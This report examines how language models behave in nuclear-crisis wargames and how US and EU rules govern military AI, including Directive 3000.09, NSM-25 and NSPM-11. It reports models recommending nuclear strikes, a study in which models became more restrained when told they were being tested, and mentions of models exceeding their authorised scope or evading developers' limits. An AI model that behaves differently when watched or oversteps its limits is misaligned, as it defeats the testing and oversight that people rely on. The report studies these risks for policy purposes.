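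The game also simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent that the change was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices to it twice. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Even if a person had approved that order, it could still have led to nuclear war, because approval does not prevent mistakes in carrying out an order.

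The 95% figure is a poor forecast of what governments advised by AI would do. In the game, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. Players who held back therefore tended to lose, and they got no credit for avoiding a disaster by conceding. The result does show that these models would cross the nuclear threshold to win, at least in a game. If an adviser with the same habits drew up a leader's options, the list might include no concessions, and even the mildest option could be an escalation.

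In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models on single decisions and got a very different result. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which supplies the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

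*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), the third study, made restraint as unattractive as possible. It gave nine models the last round of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt didn't mention civilians. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared.

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
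|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis between two nuclear powers, where escalation gains territory | 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options for a named country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move of a board game against an opponent who cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers, depending on language and scenario |

Part of the gap arises because a game has many turns in which a model could use a nuclear weapon, while the other two studies count single answers. But that can't fully explain the difference between under 2% and at least 93%. Calling GPT-5.2 restrained or reckless makes little sense without describing the situation.

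### The same question, a different answer

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs and chose a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did so for 42% of them.

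An officer who asks once sees only one of these answers and can't know that the next might have been the opposite. A simple improvement would be to ask the question several times and show how the answers vary. But consistent answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

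The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since some governments do rely more on nuclear threats than others. Still, a model that predicts an adversary's behaviour from such a pattern could mislead an American officer.

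Touchent changed only the language. In the scenario where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, with 30 runs in each language. Using Japanese would not stop every model from launching, since five of the nine launched in nearly every condition regardless of language. But when an English prompt also told Claude to write out all its analysis in English, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. Officials might add such an instruction so that a person can check the reasoning before approving.

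Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts described five features of the war as high or low, giving 32 combinations: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged every combination ten times with the basic prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

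The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, and the score fell for all 20 models. It also changed which factor affected their answers most, from the chance of success for 17 models with the basic prompt to civilian victims for 12 models with the extra sentence. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less effect, and there was no clear general increase in the effect of civilian harm.

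The models may have treated "human values" as an instruction to be humane, or they may have responded differently because they were being tested. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who approves a system based on its test results, because a system may look more restrained in a test than it will be in a crisis if the test prompt contains cues that the prompts in use lack.

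### From a menu to a military staff

Most of these experiments ruled out things that a real staff officer can do, such as asking for more intelligence, suggesting a private message to the adversary or proposing a strike that goes ahead only if talks fail. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. Those last 14 answers all proposed cooperation with conditions. A fixed menu can make a model look more hostile or decisive than it would be if it could write its own proposal.

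Military software may also use a language model for less visible tasks than choosing an action, such as summarising reports. An officer who reads "launch a strike" at least knows there is a decision to make. But if a summary leaves out the one report that casts doubt on the target, the officer may approve the strike even after carefully reading everything on the screen. None of the wargames tested for this kind of omission.

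The experiments did not test deployed military systems. Drinkall says results from public models do not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. A military version might have different training, fixed prompts and access to classified documents, any of which could make it more or less restrained. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configuration separately.

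Comparisons with humans are also limited. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their 43% agreement figure doesn't show whether a group of generals would have been more consistent. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares several models with human players in multi-round political crises, describes such systematic comparisons as scarce.

The exact rates are the results least likely to hold outside the experiments, because a nuclear-use rate of 95% or 2% is specific to one game and its rules. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over, since it appears in models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and in experiments with quite different designs. A military developer might reduce it with fixed prompts and a low temperature, but would have to test whether that worked.

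### How much a person's approval adds

An approval rule depends on a person who receives a model's recommendation and decides whether to follow it, but none of the wargames included such a person. Rivera and colleagues warn that automation bias could leave the model in charge in practice, but they did not test for it. One reason to take the warning seriously is that the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software.

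In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues told some of the human teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither factor had a significant effect on the teams' recommendations for using the weapon. The experts did respond to China's behaviour in the second half, so they were paying some attention to the briefing. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But an approval rule assumes that people will be more cautious when they learn that a system is unreliable, and these experts showed no clear sign of that caution.

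Governments may see an advantage in weakening human control. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because a person had less control over them. An adversary knows that a leader who can cancel an attack may lose their nerve, so the human check that prevents an accident could also make a deliberate threat less convincing.

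An officer can comply fully with a rule that only requires a person to approve an AI's recommendations and still let dangerous ones through. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations in a crisis and 10 of them are dangerous. An officer who rejects 90% of the dangerous ones lets one through. An officer who is tired or has only seconds for each recommendation might reject half of the dangerous ones and let five through.

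The wargames give rough and changeable estimates of *d* and none of *r*. Armed forces could estimate *r* by planting faulty recommendations in exercises and counting how many their officers approve. The exercises would need realistic time pressure. They would also need to include sound recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would score perfectly, even though doing so would make the system useless.

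## Why do civilian AI rules matter for weapons they do not cover?

Companies built the models in those wargames mainly for civilian customers, and civilian AI rules apply to such products. But most of these rules exempt military use, so one could object that repealing them should not make missiles more dangerous.

Civilian AI rules do not cover weapons, but they can change a model before an army buys it and affect what a government knows about the model. These effects are indirect, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

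### What the laws exclude

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(3) excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors' systems as well as armies'. It applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, so if a hospital and an army use the same image-recognition model, the Act still covers the hospital's use.

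Under Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones (as published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm). The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems more narrowly than the Act does, as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act itself, an office chatbot would be exempt when an army used it to choose targets.

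The exclusion covers national security but not public security, and the two are difficult to separate, according to Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law. A drone that patrols a border might serve both.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own Framework Convention on AI. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) counts three exemptions in it:

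- **National security.** A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, according to the text that SecurityWeek quotes. A state could therefore choose to apply it.
- **National defence.** The convention does not cover defence at all. The European Commission (2025) explains that this follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute.
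- **Research and development.** Systems not yet available for use are outside the convention, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The Commission adds that national-security activities must still comply with international human rights law. That duty comes from other treaties, so it also binds states that rely on the exemption.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A state cannot regulate how the federal government does its own work, so these laws could not restrict the Pentagon's use of a model even if they had no military exclusion. But they can affect the companies that supply the Pentagon. The laws' future is uncertain because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

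### The Pentagon buys the same models

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents based on their models, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The Pentagon has since certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for use on classified systems. In a Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms, a team led by the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines. A misunderstood command that would be a nuisance in a phone app could send drones to the wrong place.

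A civilian rule can reduce this danger even if it doesn't mention drones. For example, a rule might lead a developer to test whether its model obeys limits on what it may do. If the developer finds a fault and retrains the model, a military version built from the retrained model would include the correction. This reliability matters to both civilian and military customers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

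This mechanism has limits. Tests that check whether a model helps people make biological weapons reveal little about whether it mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. A developer might also train the military version differently, in which case a correction to the civilian version might not carry over.

These suppliers still face some binding rules after the American repeal. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission notes. A US company that sells a model in Europe has to meet them, even if it also sells to the Pentagon. But the Act gives the Pentagon no right to see the results, and a supplier could offer the Pentagon a version not sold in Europe.

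### Safety tests that developers had to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make weapons or by evading human control.

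Companies had to report three things:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general training threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

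Biden explicitly tied the rules to defence by relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president ensure that industry can supply the country's defence. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed requiring quarterly reports that September. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department noted that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models. It said products containing the new models might behave unpredictably and cause "dangerous accidents", so the government needed to know how developers had tested the models.

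The order required companies to report what they found but not to fix it, so a developer could report a poor test result and release the model anyway. Commerce also promised to keep the reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed a weapon or stopped a purchase. The survey shows that the government began to receive information, but any benefit to military safety is an inference.

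Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This second order treats Biden's order as already revoked, though people often credit it with the repeal. It required officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

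The revocation ended the presidential instruction behind the reports but left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so it was easier to reverse than the repeal of a statute would have been. No equivalent federal requirement had replaced the instruction by July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still treated mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

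### A civilian order that led to military rules

Although Executive Order 14110 mostly concerned civilian AI, section 4.8 gave the president's advisers 270 days to propose a national security memorandum. The memorandum had to cover AI for "military and intelligence purposes" and direct the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to manage risks to people's rights and safety. Biden issued it as NSM-25 in October 2024.

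NSM-25 is the clearest case of military safeguards produced by a largely civilian measure, Executive Order 14110. Trump's revocation of that order did not end NSM-25, which stayed in force for more than 16 months afterward, until NSPM-11 replaced it in June 2026. Executive Order 14179 required a review of actions taken under the revoked order, which covered NSM-25. The new order did not single out NSM-25, although it gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos that it named.

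The replacement of NSM-25 in June 2026 could have happened without the earlier repeal, because a president can rescind a memorandum at any time. The repeal showed what the new administration thought of Biden's approach and ended the process that had produced NSM-25, but neither fact proves that the repeal caused the replacement.

### Test methods from civilian agencies

Biden's order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops technical standards, to write guidelines for red-team testing. The guidelines did not cover AI in national security systems, but a method for measuring how often a model ignores its instructions could be useful to military testers as well as civilian ones. The order directed the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

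NIST also reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. Revoking Biden's order ended the presidential instruction to develop the guidelines, but it did not automatically end the agreements, because they were voluntary.

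The Pentagon could develop its own tests, and it must do so for weapons. Civilian work matters more for general-purpose models, because without it the agencies would repeat each other's research. Biden's order did not require the Pentagon to use a NIST method to approve any particular weapon, and the Pentagon may or may not have done so.

### What governments accept abroad

Executive Order 14110 committed the United States to promoting "responsible AI safety and security principles" with other nations, including its competitors. Executive Order 14179 contains no similar commitment. The administration's July 2025 AI action plan described a race for global dominance, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

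A government that rejects binding rules for its own companies may also resist them in a treaty. The treaty could require the government to pass domestic laws it opposes, and its diplomats would have trouble asking other states to accept limits that it refuses at home. But civilian AI and weapons usually have separate laws and negotiators, so a government could deregulate chatbots and still accept limits on autonomous weapons.

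The EU is an example of domestic law shaping a position abroad. Member states, not the EU, are responsible for national security. A text published by EU Monitor therefore instructs the European Commission not to discuss or take a position on national-security AI when it represents the EU at meetings of the parties to the Council of Europe's convention.

The link is less certain for the United States, because Trump's domestic orders and his diplomats' positions could both come from the same dislike of regulation. If so, restoring the civilian order alone would not change how the United States votes.

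### The partial turn of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

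Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval. An earlier draft proposed up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives had argued this would slow releases. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States.

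| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Report plans, security measures and test results | None; developers may offer access |
| Main subject of the tests | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and self-replication | Cyber capabilities |
| Who tests | The developer, which reports the results | The government |
| Role of NIST | Writes the testing guidelines | Other agencies consult it |

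The newer order is weaker in most respects, but under it government testers can examine a model directly instead of relying on the developer's account. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, the findings may also reach military users faster than a report to Commerce would have. A classified method is harder for outside researchers to check, although the order allows officials to share assessments with some of them.

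The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting models from attack. A model could pass a cybersecurity review and still recommend nuclear strikes as readily as the models in the wargames did.

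Klare argues that the June order and NSPM-11 signal a more cautious policy. He attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models have evaded their developers' limits, and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in computer code. He also cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and notes that NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing.

His reading fits cybersecurity better than military AI as a whole. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a response to a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting AI too slowly. Klare lists as a restraint the power to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct conflicts with administration policy, but this restrains companies more than the armed forces. Still, officials have not always relied on voluntary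 cooperation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The order's focus on cyber operations could help somewhat to prevent escalation, since the tests could show whether a model can attack command networks that conventional and nuclear forces share. The order does not address the risk that a model will misidentify targets or give bad advice in a crisis.

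### How strong the links are

The strongest link between civilian rules and military AI is the Pentagon's purchase of general-purpose models, because flaws in those models can reach military users even where the law exempts military use. The link from Executive Order 14110 to NSM-25 was also strong, but it no longer provides any protection. Mandatory reporting gave the government information it might otherwise have lacked, but there is no public evidence of what the Pentagon did with it. Shared test methods are a plausible link but a less well documented one. The effect of domestic deregulation on American diplomacy is the hardest to separate from other causes.

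Losing civilian safeguards matters more when the military's own tests are weaker. Suppose a civilian test catches half of the flaws that would be dangerous in military use, and the Pentagon's tests independently catch 90%. Of 100 such flaws, 5 reach the troops (100 × 0.5 × 0.1), compared with 10 if the civilian test is dropped. If the Pentagon's tests catch only 40%, 30 flaws reach the troops with the civilian test and 60 without it.

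With these invented numbers, removing the civilian test lets through 5 more flaws when military testing is good and 30 more when it is poor. Both increases would be smaller if the two tests tended to catch the same flaws.

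## Which safeguards did US military policy require, and what has changed since 2025?

How much the loss of civilian safeguards matters depends on the military's own rules. At the start of 2025, the two most important were Directive 3000.09 on weapons and a White House framework, issued under NSM-25, for many other national security uses of AI. The directive still appears to be in force with its 2023 wording. The framework ended with NSM-25 in June 2026, and it is unclear whether anything as detailed has replaced it. Software that helps people choose targets has therefore lost more of its safeguards than autonomous weapons have.

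### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate". When officials review a design, they check that it allows for human judgment in planning as well as in use. This suggests that a commander could meet the standard by deciding carefully where and when to switch a weapon on, even if nobody approves each target.

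The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. It also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, not even one that targets people, though it makes some types harder to approve than others.

The safeguards required depend largely on whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an officer sends a drone to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks, the drone is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific group. If the officer tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because it will select the targets itself.

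Semi-autonomous weapons may use software to find targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. An operator who always accepts the software's first suggestion would probably meet that condition.

### The senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the design, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. They verify that it allows human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimises failures. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
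2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The three officials now look for results instead of plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, operators must have adequate training and clear controls for switching functions off, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. Lawyers must have completed their review.
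3. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that they fall outside the original approval, the modified version needs both reviews again.

Neither checklist covers how an adversary might interpret the weapon's behaviour. The under secretary for policy could raise the question, but a weapon can pass every listed check and still cause inadvertent escalation.

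Four groups of weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

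The exemption for crewed ships covers weapons like the Phalanx gun on a warship. A weapon that selects people as targets without an operator fits none of the exemptions, so it needs senior review.

The deputy defence secretary can waive that review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The clause sets no time limit and doesn't define "urgent", so in a long war it could cover almost any new weapon. But the waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's separate requirements to test the weapon, review its legality and design it to allow human judgment still apply.

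### Testing, and what the directive leaves out

The testing duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must use realistic conditions, with an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If a system is changed after its initial operational tests, it must be tested again to check that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how extensive some of these later tests must be.

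The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no number for an acceptable level. A missile defence system in a major war and a border patrol drone in peacetime could reasonably have different limits. Without a published number, though, outsiders can't tell whether officials have relaxed the limit for either.

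The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. It therefore doesn't require senior review of an AI program that breaks into an adversary's command network, although the adversary might consider the intrusion more threatening than the loss of a drone. The directive covers only weapons, so it appears to leave out targeting software.

### What NSM-25 added

NSM-25 filled part of that gap. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set rules for AI in national security systems but left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09. It prohibited nine kinds of use. Most of these bans concerned people's rights, such as the bans on tracking individuals solely because they exercised their freedom of expression and on inferring their religion from biometric data alone.

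Three prohibitions had more to do with war:

- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates.
- They could not issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a warning to the reader.
- They could not remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

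The casualty rule covered estimates of civilian casualties, which can decide whether an attack goes ahead. If software estimates that a strike will kill two civilians when it will actually kill 20, a commander could approve it in good faith and cause an outrage that pushes the other side to retaliate. The rule let commanders use such software but required its estimates to be tested.

The framework also had a "high-impact" category for AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including risks to safety or international norms. Its examples included using biometrics alone to identify people in real time for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that could spread by itself. The list didn't include software that proposes buildings or vehicles as targets. Such software could still have met the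 general definition, but the agency using it decided whether it did.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- assess its benefits and risks, and not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks that remained
- test it in a realistic context, and not use it unless the tests confirmed that it would work as intended
- train its operators and take steps against automation bias
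- arrange human oversight, regular monitoring and a way for staff to report unsafe behaviour.

These requirements address the weaknesses seen in the wargames. For instance, realistic tests could have revealed that a model recommends force more often under a deadline, and the training might have made officers more willing to reject its advice.

The framework also gave agencies a lot of leeway. It required independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". An agency's chief AI officer could waive some or all of the safeguards in writing, but had to review the waiver at least once a year, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Agencies had 180 days to start following the practices, so the deadline fell in spring 2025, after Trump had returned to office. NSM-25 remained in force for about another year, but that alone doesn't show how thoroughly the Pentagon applied it.

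### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum, which sets out the department's plan to become "AI-first" and launches seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

The memorandum also directs officials to assume that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It does not distinguish between uses such as scheduling truck repairs and recommending strikes. The assumption may be true for scheduling repairs, but it is much less obvious for recommending strikes, because a mistake could start fighting that later improvements to the software would not undo.

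Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers" to several things, including data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing obstacles to testing, or it could mean that testing is itself an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. Because Directive 3000.09 is a policy, the board's power could extend to the directive's testing requirements, which the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. The memorandum doesn't mention the directive or explain how the two waiver powers interact. The under secretary for research and engineering, who must set up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

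The Pentagon also aims to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a thorough test of a targeting model takes ten weeks and starts at release, officials can meet that goal only by shortening the test or deploying the model before the test ends. They could avoid this choice by testing models before release or by exempting the most dangerous uses, but the memorandum contains no such exemption. Newer models may well be more reliable, but nobody can confirm that for a particular military task without testing the new model on it.

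Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to make "any lawful use", the term that Anthropic refused, part of contracts for AI services.

### Did the strategy remove the human-judgment requirement?

The public text of the January memorandum mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, read the memorandum as removing the requirement for human judgment, which the text doesn't support. A defence secretary can change the directive, but omitting it from a memorandum about speeding up AI adoption doesn't repeal it.

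Later events also count against this reading. In June, Bloomberg still described the human-judgment standard as current policy. That same month, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which would have been an odd order if the directive's central requirement had already been removed.

The concern still has some basis. Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Under Directive 3000.09, AI in weapons must follow a separate document, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Officials could change what weapons developers must do by rewriting that document, without changing the directive. The memorandum also has a classified annex, and outsiders cannot check its effect on the human-judgment standard.

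A fairer criticism is that the strategy put pressure on the testing and review that human judgment depends on. An operator can't reliably judge when to trust a weapon if nobody has tested how it fails.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the revision, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and reported the changes in June, in an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

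The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

A chapter about the future doesn't authorise anyone to use such a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 already allowed the Pentagon to approve one. But planners may buy equipment and train staff for the kind of war the chapter describes. If they design a headquarters around software that starts attacks by itself, they may later find it hard to go back to approving each attack.

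The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, and has new material on reducing harm to civilians. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them, which leaves commanders without a test for when they are relying on AI too much.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is a stronger promise than any in the directive. But a rule with the same wording would give the public more protection, because officials can abandon a statement to a reporter without following a formal procedure. They could also read "critical" narrowly.

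### NSPM-11, clause by clause

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also promises "rigorous oversight", and some of its clauses support faster adoption while others support oversight.

The clause on assurance requires all AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robust systems keep working in varied conditions, including some they were not designed for. A robust warning system might have correctly handled the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. Controllable systems let people monitor what happens and correct it. The clause also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

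The clause sets sound goals but doesn't say what should happen if a system falls short. Under the NSM-25 framework, an agency was not supposed to use high-impact AI unless realistic tests had confirmed that it worked. NSPM-11 leaves such details to later documents, including standard test methods that the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit. Good methods could make the new duty stricter than the old one, because the framework let agencies decide how to test.

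The same clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The limit on modifications could help prevent accidents, because a supplier could not quietly replace the version the military had tested. But the clause would also stop a supplier from switching off a system it believed had become dangerous, so the government would have to notice the danger and act on it.

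The accountability clause prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are answerable for meeting "these obligations", which mainly concern the rights of Americans. The clause imposes no duties on casualty estimates, target selection or escalation. Commanders are still responsible for their attacks, but under the law of war rather than this clause.

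As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. A company could lose its contracts under this clause if it repeatedly tried to restrict lawful military uses, or if its model repeatedly failed tests, since reliability is also part of the policy.

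NSPM-11 then rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework's text says it was written to fulfil a section of NSM-25, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The prohibited uses and the detailed duties for high-impact AI therefore lost their presidential authority on 5 June. Some of those uses, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, were illegal before NSM-25 and still are. The rule on casualty estimates is a greater loss because it set a specific standard for testing and oversight.

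The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI. A classified annex was due by the same deadline. The new policy could restore many of the framework's safeguards, or it could be much thinner, because NSPM-11 specifies little beyond reporting and implementation requirements and, where appropriate, consistency with the rules for civilian agencies. It is unclear whether officials issued the policy on time or what they wrote.

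Even if both arrived on time, there was a gap, because the old framework ended at once and its successor was not due until September. The Pentagon's own AI policies remained in force for targeting software in the meantime, but the presidential requirement to assess the software's risks no longer applied, even as the administration was pressing for faster adoption.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 supports constitutional rights in words only. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. The second description fits NSPM-11 better. NSPM-11 keeps several goals that a safety official would want, but it removed the detailed rules before their replacements were ready.

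### The missing update to Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned in June that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

No mention of the updated directive has been found in news coverage through early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or Hegseth may have issued the directive without making it public. The targeting doctrine, for example, went unreported for about two months after its approval. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one known to the public, but officials may now be using a newer one.

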